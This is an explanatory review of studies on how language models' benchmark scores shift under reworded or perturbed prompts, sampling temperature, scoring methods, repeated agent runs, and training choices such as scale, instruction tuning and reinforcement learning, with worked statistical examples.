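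These figures are larger than the effect of a typical edit because they show the worst one in each group. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst word-level edit, adding runs of extra spaces, lowered the score by 6.5 points. Typing errors lowered it by 4.3 points, and the average drop across all six word-level edits was 3.2. Padding the prompt with spaces raised the score by 1.5 points, so differences of a point or two may mean little. The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 is also uncertain because, with only six tests, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's word-level drop runs from 4 to 17 points.

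Models performed worse as the number of typing errors grew, and combinations of edits usually reduced performance more than single edits did. Some pairs of edits lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by as much as 45%.

### Rankings and the split of variance

A single edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. This figure includes swaps between two neighbours, and some of the models had nearly equal scores before the edit. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, shows better how far the models moved. Swapping two neighbours among six models gives 0.94, and moving one model by three places gives 0.66. The average correlation was 0.91 for extra spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for added quotation marks and 0.63 for added line breaks. The extra spaces therefore barely affected the ranking, but the added quotation marks or line breaks would mislead anyone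 choosing a model by its position.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variation in each model's results into a part that comes from the difficulty of the questions and a part that comes from the edits. The formula has the same form as the one that separates the effect of wording from that of the sampler. If q is the share of a question's versions that the model answers correctly, then

total variance = Var(q) + E[q (1 − q)]

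where both terms on the right are taken over the questions. The second term is the part that comes from the edits, and the brittleness score is that term divided by the total.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 questions in every version, 20 in half of their versions and 20 in none. Its accuracy is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The edits contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 of that, which gives a brittleness score of 0.05 / 0.21 ≈ 24%.

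For most of the open models, the edits accounted for about half of the variance. At 65% accuracy, that would mean two versions of the same question have different outcomes about 23% of the time. The share was above 25% for the commercial models. At 77% accuracy, a share of 25% corresponds to different outcomes about 9% of the time.

A model can have a high brittleness score even when few of its answers change. Suppose a model solves 90% of the questions in every version and the remaining 10% in four versions out of five. Its accuracy is 98% and two versions of a question have different outcomes only 3% of the time, yet its brittleness score is 82% because there is hardly any other variation. This may partly explain why the share was over half on MMLU, where many models now do well. The score also depends on which edits the researchers choose, since harsher ones would raise it.

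### Does extra computation help?

Romanou and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without written reasoning before its answers. They applied three of the most harmful word-level edits: typing errors, deleted common words and extra spaces. These edits lowered the model's score by an average of 2.8 points without written reasoning and 2.4 points with it, making the drop about 15% smaller.

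The reasoning did more for accuracy in general. Over about 84,000 questions, it corrected 4.1% of the answers and made 1.7% wrong. A judge model rated the reasoning slightly lower when the prompt contained errors, and wrong answers tended to come with worse reasoning. Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects a model only when the edit does not disrupt the reasoning itself. The correlation between poor reasoning and wrong answers supports this only weakly, because a hard question could cause both. The experiment also covered only one model and did not test how the benefit changes with longer reasoning.

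### How much of the sensitivity comes from the scoring?

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring software does not recognise. If a new prompt makes the model write "the second option" instead of "B", its measured accuracy may drop although its answer has not changed. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such scoring errors account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts.

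They tested seven models with 12 templates per test, using greedy decoding. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. On multiple-choice tests, the conventional method took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice and ignored its written answer. For comparison, they had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each written answer matched the correct one.

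On the science test ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B scored between 25% and 90% with the conventional scoring method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, which is inconsistent with a standard deviation of 0.5, since 12 scores with that range would have one of at least 3.5.) The judge also made the rankings of the four open models more stable. Their average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on this test, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder GPQA. On a mathematics test, where the conventional method used a more flexible answer-matching program, the two methods gave equally stable results.

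These results show that poor scoring can make models look far more sensitive to rewording than they are. But a stable average can also hide changes in individual answers, so a check by human annotators is more informative. The annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each of six tests under all 12 templates. Some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one on 27% of the questions overall, and on 48% of those from GPQA.

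Hua and colleagues present the same data as evidence of stability, because all 12 templates had the same outcome on the other 73% of questions. Requiring all 12 to match is strict, and comparing templates in pairs gives a lower rate of change. The reported Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.81, which implies that two templates had different outcomes on at most about 9% of the questions. Most answers therefore did not depend on the template, but some sensitivity remained after the scoring errors were removed.

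Brittlebench is open to the same objection. Its software counts a multiple-choice answer only if the model puts the letter inside a particular tag, and its results suggest that models often failed to do this. When the prompt included worked examples, adding quotation marks lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 33% to 11%. Random guessing would score about 20 to 25% on most of these tests, so the model must often have given no answer the software could read. The model's 21.6-point drop, the largest in the table above, also took its score below 22%.

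In the experiment on written reasoning, the researchers left out questions for which the software could not find an answer in the model's output. On the remaining questions, the three word-level edits lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, by 2.8 points when it answered without reasoning, compared with 4.3 to 6.5 points in the main results. The comparison is rough because the two analyses weight the six tests differently, but it suggests that unreadable answers caused part of the drop but not all of it.

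On Brittlebench's programming test, word-level edits to the prompts reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 48% to 2%, because models copied the errors into their code. If a prompt splits the word "number" in two and the model copies the split, the program will not run, even if its logic is right.

The studies disagree partly because they tested different changes to the prompt. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions around a question, while the most consistent losses in Brittlebench came from damage to the words of the question. Rigid scoring probably explains much of the largest drops, especially in small models, but it does not explain away the effect of typing errors. A correct answer in the wrong format is still a failure if another program has to read it, although it is not evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

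### Are better prompts more stable?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, studied 132,000 prompts to find out what makes some more stable than others. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as writing code, stories and calculations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each one ten times. The rewrites changed the instruction's wording or style, surrounded it with irrelevant facts, made it vaguer or added typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all the versions, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

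For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean score of its 11 versions and their standard deviation. Instructions with higher means had smaller spreads, and the best-fitting line was

mean = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

On this line, an instruction with a standard deviation of 5 has a mean of about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 has a mean of about 72. The line accounts for 70% of the variation in the means. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but it compares prompts given to a single model and doesn't cover larger or smaller models.

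Arithmetic could explain much of the relationship. Suppose a normal answer scores 90 and a bad one scores 30. If none of the 11 answers is bad, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is zero. With one bad answer, the mean is 85 and the standard deviation is 17. With two, they are 79 and 23. Bad answers lower the mean and increase the spread, so mean and spread would be linked even if good prompts had no special property that made them stable.

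The scoring may also have widened the spread. The judge saw all 11 answers together and was told to use the whole scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. A vaguer instruction can also justify a different answer, so some of the spread is not brittleness. Each version got only one answer, so any randomness from the sampler counts as an effect of the wording.

Xie and colleagues noticed that stable, high-scoring prompts tended to use technical terms and to state exactly what the model should do. Their experiment provides better evidence than this correlation. They built a program that adds both features to a prompt and tested it on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task.

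| Task | Mean score, before and after | Standard deviation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 → 83.2 | 13.0 → 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 → 80.3 | 14.2 → 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 → 78.5 | 13.1 → 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 → 84.7 | 11.8 → 8.4 |
| Health | 83.5 → 81.5 | 8.7 → 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 → 72.6 | 9.1 → 4.3 |

More specific prompts made the scores more stable on every task, but on health questions and creative writing they also made the answers worse on average. Part of the gain in stability comes from asking for something narrower. In one example, a request for a function that sorts a list was changed to ask for a particular sorting method, QuickSort, which leaves less room for the answer to vary. Writing more specific prompts is useful advice for someone who knows exactly what they want, but it does not make the model itself less sensitive to wording.

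### When the answer should change

A model that subtracts the small kiwis reacts to a detail it should ignore. Models also make the opposite mistake of overlooking a detail that matters. When Ismailov and Asanova changed a pivotal word in a programming exercise, many models still solved the original exercise. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this mistake in mathematics.

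One problem has ten people at a round table, three of whom are chosen at random to give a presentation. The original version asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten sets of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in order, and the question asks for the probability that the first and third presenters both sit next to the second. There are now 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 choices qualify and the answer is 1/36.

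Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered problem in half of 20 attempts. In about 30% of its errors, it reduced the new problem to the old one and answered 1/12.

The full test has 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, an existing problem set. Mathematically trained annotators made two small edits to each problem, one simple and one hard, and both changed the answer. The original method still worked after the simple edit, but the hard edit required a different and more difficult method.

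| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The two strongest models did about as well after the simple edit as before it, so they had not just memorised the answers. All 18 models in the study scored lower after the hard edit. The new problems are harder, and people would probably do worse on them too, so the drop alone does not show that the models missed the change.

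Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each model to separate the two causes. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation, meaning that the model assumed the original conditions still held or used the original method without checking that it applied. o1-mini got 21.5% of the hard versions wrong, so memorisation would account for failures on up to about 9% of them. This estimate is rough because it is based on only eight solutions attributed to memorisation out of the 20 read.

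Showing a model the original problem with its solution could make this mistake more likely, because some models followed the example without noticing that the new problem was different. The models in the study all date from early 2025 or before, so the error rates do not describe current models.

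## How reliable the strongest models are when questions are repeated and varied

In ordinary use, a language model's answers vary both because people word the same request differently and because the sampler draws each answer at random. A single experiment can measure both effects by writing several wordings of every question and running each wording several times.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose a model answers one question under three wordings, and each run scores 1 or 0. If the success rate for a wording is p, the variance of its scores is p(1 − p).

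| Wording | Success rate | Variance of its runs | Squared distance from the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.0225 |
| Second | 90% | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| Third | 55% | 0.2475 | 0.0625 |
| Average | 80% | 0.128 | 0.032 |

The variance within a wording, 0.128, comes from the sampler, and the variance between wordings is 0.032. They add up to 0.160, the variance of any run with an 80% chance of success (0.8 × 0.2). The sampler therefore accounts for four fifths of the variance here and the wording for one fifth.

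Lowering the temperature can reliably remove only the variance within each wording. Under greedy decoding, the model always gets a given wording right or always gets it wrong, apart from rounding effects. If the greedy answer is right for all three wordings, the variance between them also disappears. But the greedy answer to the third wording may be wrong despite its 55% success rate, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, not the most likely answer. Repeated runs would then agree, but the success rates would be 100%, 100% and 0%, and the variance between wordings would rise to 0.222, more than the original total.

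Measuring the split takes more than a few runs, because chance makes the wordings look more different than they are. With ten runs per wording, the apparent variance between these three would average 0.040 instead of the true 0.032. Subtracting (1 − 1/V) × W / n from the apparent variance corrects this on average, where V is the number of wordings, n is the number of runs per wording, and W is the variance within a wording.

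A stricter test requires the model to succeed every time on every wording. With four runs of each wording, the chance of twelve successes is 0.95⁴ × 0.90⁴ × 0.55⁴, or 4.9%. If all three wordings had a success rate of 80%, it would be 6.9%. For a given average success rate, this chance is lower when the rate varies between wordings of a question, whereas pass^k is higher when the rate varies between questions.

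### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a test of this stricter kind in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from several providers on 544 elementary prompts. Its name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. In one prompt, the model is shown a picture of a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word. In another, it must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

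The prompts form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that each family has a seed question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A new picture or a different set of objects can change the correct answer, whereas Brittlebench's edits were meant to preserve it. If a model solves the seed but fails a variation, the cause may therefore be a slightly harder question rather than brittleness in the strict sense.

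Kelly and colleagues' main score is family pass^4, which builds on the pass^k measure from τ-bench. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers sampled each prompt six times, without a system prompt, web search or the ability to run code. The pass^k formula gives the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct, which is 100% if all six are correct, 33% if five are and 7% if four are. Multiplying the chances for the four prompts would give the family's score, so one wrong answer out of 24 would cut it from 100% to 33%.

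Most of the leading models were probably sampled at their default settings, because their providers restrict temperature. Developers who use these models can't lower the temperature to reduce the errors caused by sampling.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth, at 80.5%. Faisal also reports 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

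All five leading models scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once. If one success in 16 attempts is enough, this standard is very easy to meet, since a model with an even chance on every attempt would fail only one family in 65,536. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4 the Family Reliability Gap, and it ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Because nearly every model scored close to 100% on family pass@4, the gap adds little information to family pass^4.

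The single-try scores are more useful for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly. If it had a 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get 16 right in a row only 70% of the time, but it actually did so 92.4% of the time. Its errors must therefore cluster in a few families. If they all fell in 7.6% of the families, or about ten, the model would still answer about 71% of the prompts in those families correctly.

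Family pass^4 can't separate errors caused by sampling from errors caused by varying the prompt. Suppose a model always solves three prompts in one family and never solves the fourth, while in another family it has a 75% chance of solving each prompt on each attempt. It scores zero on the first family and 1% on the second. The total variance in correctness is 0.1875 in both families, but it lies entirely between prompts in the first and entirely within them in the second. Reducing randomness might therefore help with the second family but wouldn't help with the first. The six answers to each prompt can distinguish these cases, although six is few for a precise estimate.

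The ranking is also less certain than the decimal places make it look. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the researchers calculated confidence intervals by randomly resampling whole families of prompts 10,000 times, which accounts for similarity between prompts in the same family. With 136 families, the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra could extend up to about 4.5 points either side of its score. Its lead over the fifth-placed model is probably real, but models a few points apart could easily swap places on a new set of families.

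### Images and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so prompts with images would produce most of the errors even if they were no harder than the rest. On average, a prompt with an image produced at least about twice as many errors as one without.

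Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. This may be because a network can use a chain of thought to recheck a calculation, since every number is in the text, but may not be able to recover a detail it missed when it processed the picture. Such an error could also recur on every run, and then voting over several runs would not correct it.

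### Questions chosen because models failed them

The exam's main limitation is the way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They started from widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by language models, built a trial set of 500 prompts and sorted the skills involved into 23 categories. They then wrote new seed questions for each category. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers judged that a failure on it would look absurd. The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite.

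This filter removes most of the questions that models handle reliably. A question that each of the five models failed once in a thousand attempts would have only a 2% chance of producing an error in 20 attempts and staying in the set, while one they failed 20% of the time would have a 99% chance.

Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 easy questions are of the first kind and 50 are of the second. The average failure rate is then 1.1%. About 19 questions of the first kind and 49 of the second would pass the filter, and their average failure rate would be 14.5%, or 13 times that of the full set.

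The distortion is probably smaller in the real exam, because the leading models are newer than the panel and may have overcome some of its weaknesses. The variations may also be easier than the seeds, since the rule about earlier failures applied to the seeds. Even so, the scores can't show how often a model fails on easy questions in general. The best model's 7.6% is the share of families in which at least one of 16 answers was wrong, and those families come from questions already known to cause trouble. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, instead takes the result to mean that even the best model fails on roughly one in thirteen easy questions.

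The filter may also affect the ranking. Four of the five panel models came from Google and Anthropic, so the set probably contains more questions that are hard for those companies' models. If their newer models share some of these weaknesses, this would favour OpenAI's models, which ranked first and second.

The questions aren't trivial for people either. According to Faisal, four human raters answered each seed, and it was kept only if at least three were right. The raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, so one of the four was wrong on about 37% of the seeds. The best models were more accurate than the raters on a single try. The raters answered each seed only once, so their score doesn't show how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

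The exam does show how models compare on known weak points. It will be hard to game because Google DeepMind published only 112 of the prompts and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train their models on them. A public competition running until 15 December 2026 offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If later versions include these questions, the exam will stay difficult, but its scores still won't measure how often models fail in ordinary use.

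### Repeated runs of agents

Kelly and colleagues limited their exam to single questions without tools, so that the results would reflect the model alone. When a model works as an agent, errors can build up over many steps, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. With a 97% chance of success at each step, a task that needs 23 correct steps would fail slightly more than half the time.

Repeated-run tests of agents became established with τ-bench in 2024. Yao and colleagues had the agent deal with a simulated customer, then compared the final state of a shop's or airline's database with the correct one. They wrote each customer's instructions so that the conversation could vary but only one outcome was right, and looked for ambiguities by running every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo.

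In the main experiments, the agent ran at T = 0 and the customer at T = 1. The agent's sampling therefore contributed almost nothing to GPT-4o's inconsistency on the retail tasks, and lowering the agent's temperature could not have removed it. Most of the inconsistency must have come from differences in what the customer wrote, which changed the agent's input and could change the course of the conversation.

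*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports a more recent and broader test. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have since been superseded. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them, such as wrong reference answers.

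Each agent ran every task five times. The outcome consistency of a task, (2p − 1)², equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so average consistency over tasks is one minus four times the average variance within a task. The variance of 0.128 in the example with three wordings would correspond to a consistency of 0.49. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest and 0.04 if two do. Five runs make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are, because a task with an even chance of success would score 0.2 on average instead of zero.

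Outcome consistency was low to modest for every model, and even the frontier models did not reliably improve on both τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while agents can fail in more ways on open-ended web tasks. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

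The temperature settings make the trend harder to interpret. Rabanser and colleagues set T = 0 wherever a model allowed it and left reasoning models at their default settings. Many older models therefore ran without sampling randomness, while newer reasoning models ran with it, which could hide some of the progress in consistency.

Because repeated failure counts as much as repeated success, an agent with a 10% chance of success on every task has a consistency of 0.64, the same as one with a 90% chance. This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues offer another explanation, that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

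The researchers tested sensitivity to the input by having GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that imitate hurried users, with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments. A question about the population of France's capital became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". Most frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA, perhaps because a slightly different reading of the question can lead to an entirely different web search.

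Technical disturbances caused less trouble. The researchers gave each tool call a 20% chance of returning an error or timing out, and separately changed data formats, for example writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. Most models recovered well from both. The simulated faults often cleared when the agent repeated its request, so longer outages would be a harder test.

The score for rewording is accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. If a model solved ten tasks it had previously failed and failed ten it had previously solved, the score would still be 1, although 20 outcomes had changed. On τ-bench, the small number of tasks adds uncertainty, since each makes up almost 4% of the score.

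ShellBench, released in November 2026, covers newer models and many more runs. Faisal (2026), in *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks*, reports that 12 models attempted 100 everyday jobs, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, in 53,100 graded runs. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, did best and completed 62.5%. Because that is an average success rate, the chance of two successes in a row on the same task could be anywhere from 39% to 62.5%, depending on how the failures are spread over the tasks.

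## How far scale and training reduce brittleness

Newer models are usually larger than older ones and have had more kinds of training, so comparing generations does not show which change made a model more stable. Experiments that vary one factor at a time, or compare closely related models, provide better evidence.

### Size, instruction tuning and worked examples

Larger models tolerated higher temperatures in Li and colleagues' tests, and within a family they looped less. Qin, Wang and colleagues tested whether larger models are also less sensitive to formatting in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026). They compared 50 open models using a measure of how the words in a question interact.

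The measure starts from the log odds of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of everything else. The researchers hide some of the words behind a filler token and record how the log odds change. Suppose a question asks what "green hand" means (a beginner):

| Words left visible | Log odds of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | −2.0 |
| "green" | −1.5 |
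| "hand" | −1.8 |
| Both | 2.0 |

Alone, "green" adds 0.5 and "hand" adds 0.2, which would bring the log odds to −1.3. With both words visible they are 2.0, so the combination adds another 3.3. This extra effect is the interaction between the two words. For any set S of words, it is

I(S) = sum over all subsets R of S of (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × v(R)

where v(R) is the log odds when only the words in R are visible, and |S| and |R| are the numbers of words in the two sets. The calculation needs every combination of hidden words, so a question with 13 words takes 8,192 runs for each prompt format.

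The researchers then change the format, for example from "Answers:" to "ANSWERS::", and calculate the interactions again. They rescale them so that the strongest has size 1 and ignore those below 0.1 in both formats. If an interaction has strength a in one format and b in the other, its instability is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2)

Instability is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the sign flips. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, an instability of 0.03. The interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, an instability of 2. A model's sensitivity score is its average instability over interactions, questions and pairs of formats.

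Scores on the science test ARC ranged from 1.27 for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B to 1.75 for the base version of Mistral 7B. The table shows some of the comparisons.

| Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned, 0.5B to 72B | 1.68 | 1.27 |
| Llama 2 chat, 7B to 70B | 1.69 | 1.43 |
| OLMo 2 instruction-tuned, 7B to 32B | 1.63 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, base to instruction-tuned | 1.66 | 1.47 |
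| Llama 2 7B, base to chat | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| OLMoE, base to instruction-tuned | 1.71 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3 instruction-tuned, sparse 30B to dense 4B | 1.58 | 1.48 |

Larger size and instruction tuning usually reduced brittleness, but OLMo 2 hardly improved above 7 billion parameters and tuning made no difference for OLMoE. The model family also mattered a lot. Qwen2-7B scored 1.37, better than the newer Qwen2.5-32B at 1.43. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between base and tuned models to supervised fine-tuning, but some of the tuned models, including Llama 2 chat, also went through reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two methods.

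Sparse models were more sensitive to formatting than dense ones that use a similar number of parameters per token. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the format can send the input through different parts of a sparse network. Grover had found no sign that sparsity makes a model more sensitive to temperature. The two results are compatible because temperature acts only after the network has computed its logits. However, the formatting result comes from four pairs of models, and in two of them the dense model used about a third more parameters per token.

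Adding worked examples to the prompt lowered sensitivity in every model tested, and in most models the first example had the largest effect. The prompts with examples also included an instruction, absent from the basic formats, to choose one option and reply with its letter. This instruction may explain part of the drop in sensitivity seen with the first example.

All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words. Interactions involving more than two thirds of the words were the least stable to begin with and improved least.

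The scores overstate how erratic the models' answers are. A shift from 0.11 to −0.01 counts as much as one from 1 to −1, and most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. But the ranking is still informative, because models with lower scores gave the same answer across formats more often.

Qin and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's final hidden states under different formats. Instruction tuning reduced this distance in only 9 of 15 pairs of models. This result is further reason to doubt Liu and Chu's view that the distance between hidden states explains sensitivity to wording.

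Studies that look only at answers find less benefit from scale. Sadrieh cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues of the same Llama 2 chat models, which found that the standard deviation of performance across wordings rose slightly, from 0.133 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B model. The larger model scored as low as 9.4% with its worst wordings, 45 points below its score with the best ones. One reason may be that a weak model's performance varies little because it fails under every wording, while a stronger model has more correct answers to lose when the wording changes.

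### Training on many wordings

The direct approach is to train a model on several wordings of each question. Sadrieh tested ways of doing this by training four base models on 48 datasets and evaluating them on 11 others with tasks the models had not seen.

Each wording produces a gradient, a list of how much to adjust every parameter. Ordinary training averages these, but the wordings often disagree. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions on 57% of parameters, and averaging lost about a fifth of the gradients' size. Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for merging separately trained models:

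1. It sets the smallest 20% of the adjustments from each wording to zero.
2. For each parameter, it adds up the rest and takes the sign of the total.
3. It averages only the adjustments that have this sign.

Suppose four wordings call for adjustments of 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1 to one parameter, and the first step removes the 0.1. The remaining three have a positive sum, so Prompt-TIES averages only the positive ones, 0.6 and 0.4, and adjusts the parameter by 0.5. A plain average of all four would be 0.2. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops adjustments at random instead of dropping the smallest.

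Sadrieh scored each generated answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct text. For each question, he calculated the variance of this score across wordings, leaving out questions that the model never solved. The table compares Prompt-TIES with ordinary training on the same wordings in random order.

| Model | Variance, ordinary | Variance, Prompt-TIES | Average score, ordinary | Average score, Prompt-TIES |
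|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.114 | 0.067 | 52.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.124 | 0.056 | 54.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 0.026 | 65.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 | 0.034 | 59.9% | 55.0% |

Prompt-TIES roughly halved the variance in the two small models but lowered their accuracy by 0.7 and 2.2 points. It helped the larger models little or not at all, and Qwen3 8B lost almost 5 points. Sadrieh had trained the larger models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and he suspects that merging gradients one parameter at a time does not work well with LoRA. He also did not tune the learning rate for Prompt-TIES, and doing so might reduce the loss of accuracy.

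The gain is much smaller by other measures. When Sadrieh scored the models by which of the listed answers they rated most likely, the variance fell by 8% for the small Llama model and 2% for the small Qwen model. The gap between the best and worst wording of a dataset shrank only from 31 to 29 points for Llama and from 20 to 18 for Qwen. Sadrieh fairly objects that supplying the list of answers hides changes in what a model would write, but the two results together suggest that much of the improvement was in how the models expressed their answers.

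The effect of model size also depended on how the models answered. Variance was about 73% lower in the 8B models than in the small ones when they wrote their answers, but only 7% to 11% lower when they rated listed answers.

Training on more wordings reduced the variance, with diminishing returns, and the reduction was larger on the training tasks than on unseen ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, going from one wording per dataset to about five cut the variance by 58% on new questions from the training tasks and by 23% on unseen tasks. For Qwen3 0.6B, the reductions were 52% and 7%. The runs with more wordings also trained for more steps, so some of the benefit may come from the extra training.

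Large differences between wordings remained after training. Across the training methods, the average gap between the best and worst wording ranged from 34% of the average score for Llama 3.1 8B to 57% for Llama 3.2 1B.

### Reinforcement learning and temperature

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model samples several answers to a problem and training makes the tokens of the successful ones more likely. This tends to lower the entropy of the model's choices. Suppose a model can start a problem with method A or method B, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and that the methods succeed at rates r_A and r_B. Each training step of size η widens the logit gap between them, on average, by

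2η × p(1 − p) × (r_A − r_B)

As long as A works even slightly better, the gap keeps growing, and the model eventually almost stops using B. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If the agent were always choosing between two tokens and the entropy is in nats (natural-log units), the less likely token's probability would have dropped from about 5% to 1.3%.

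Lower entropy should make a model less sensitive to temperature. If training multiplied all logit gaps by 1.5, the model at T = 0.9 would behave as it previously did at T = 0.6, and any collapse would occur at a temperature 1.5 times as high. This is an inference from the softmax formula, and real training does not scale all gaps equally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), a model trained with reinforcement learning needed T = 0.9 on a set of competition problems to reach the entropy that its base model, Qwen2.5-7B, had at T = 0.6. The base model's performance dropped above T = 1, while the trained model's stayed relatively stable across the temperatures tested. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested another trained model, Qwen3-4B, at T = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The model's pass@256 on 120 competition problems was 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1%,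 a range of about four problems, but most models are stable at these temperatures.

But low entropy alone does not protect accuracy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) trained a model to be more certain without telling it which answers were right. Its average accuracy on four mathematics tests fell steadily as the temperature rose, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning often became more accurate. The difference must depend on both which tokens gain probability and how concentrated the distribution is. Other kinds of later training matter too. La Rosa found that Hermes-3 lost half as much accuracy between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3 as Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same base model but different later training.

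This does not imply that reinforcement learning makes a model less sensitive to rewording. As with image classifiers, multiplying every logit by the same factor adds no protection, because the correct token's lead has to grow proportionally more than the effect of the rewording. The temperature experiments above did not vary the wording, and Sadrieh leaves the effect of reinforcement learning on prompt robustness to future work.

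### What lower entropy costs

Training also makes a model's answers less diverse. Suppose only method B solves a certain problem. If the model uses B on 20% of attempts, it has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If training cuts that share to 1%, the chance falls to 10%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports this pattern across several models. The trained versions did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them with many.

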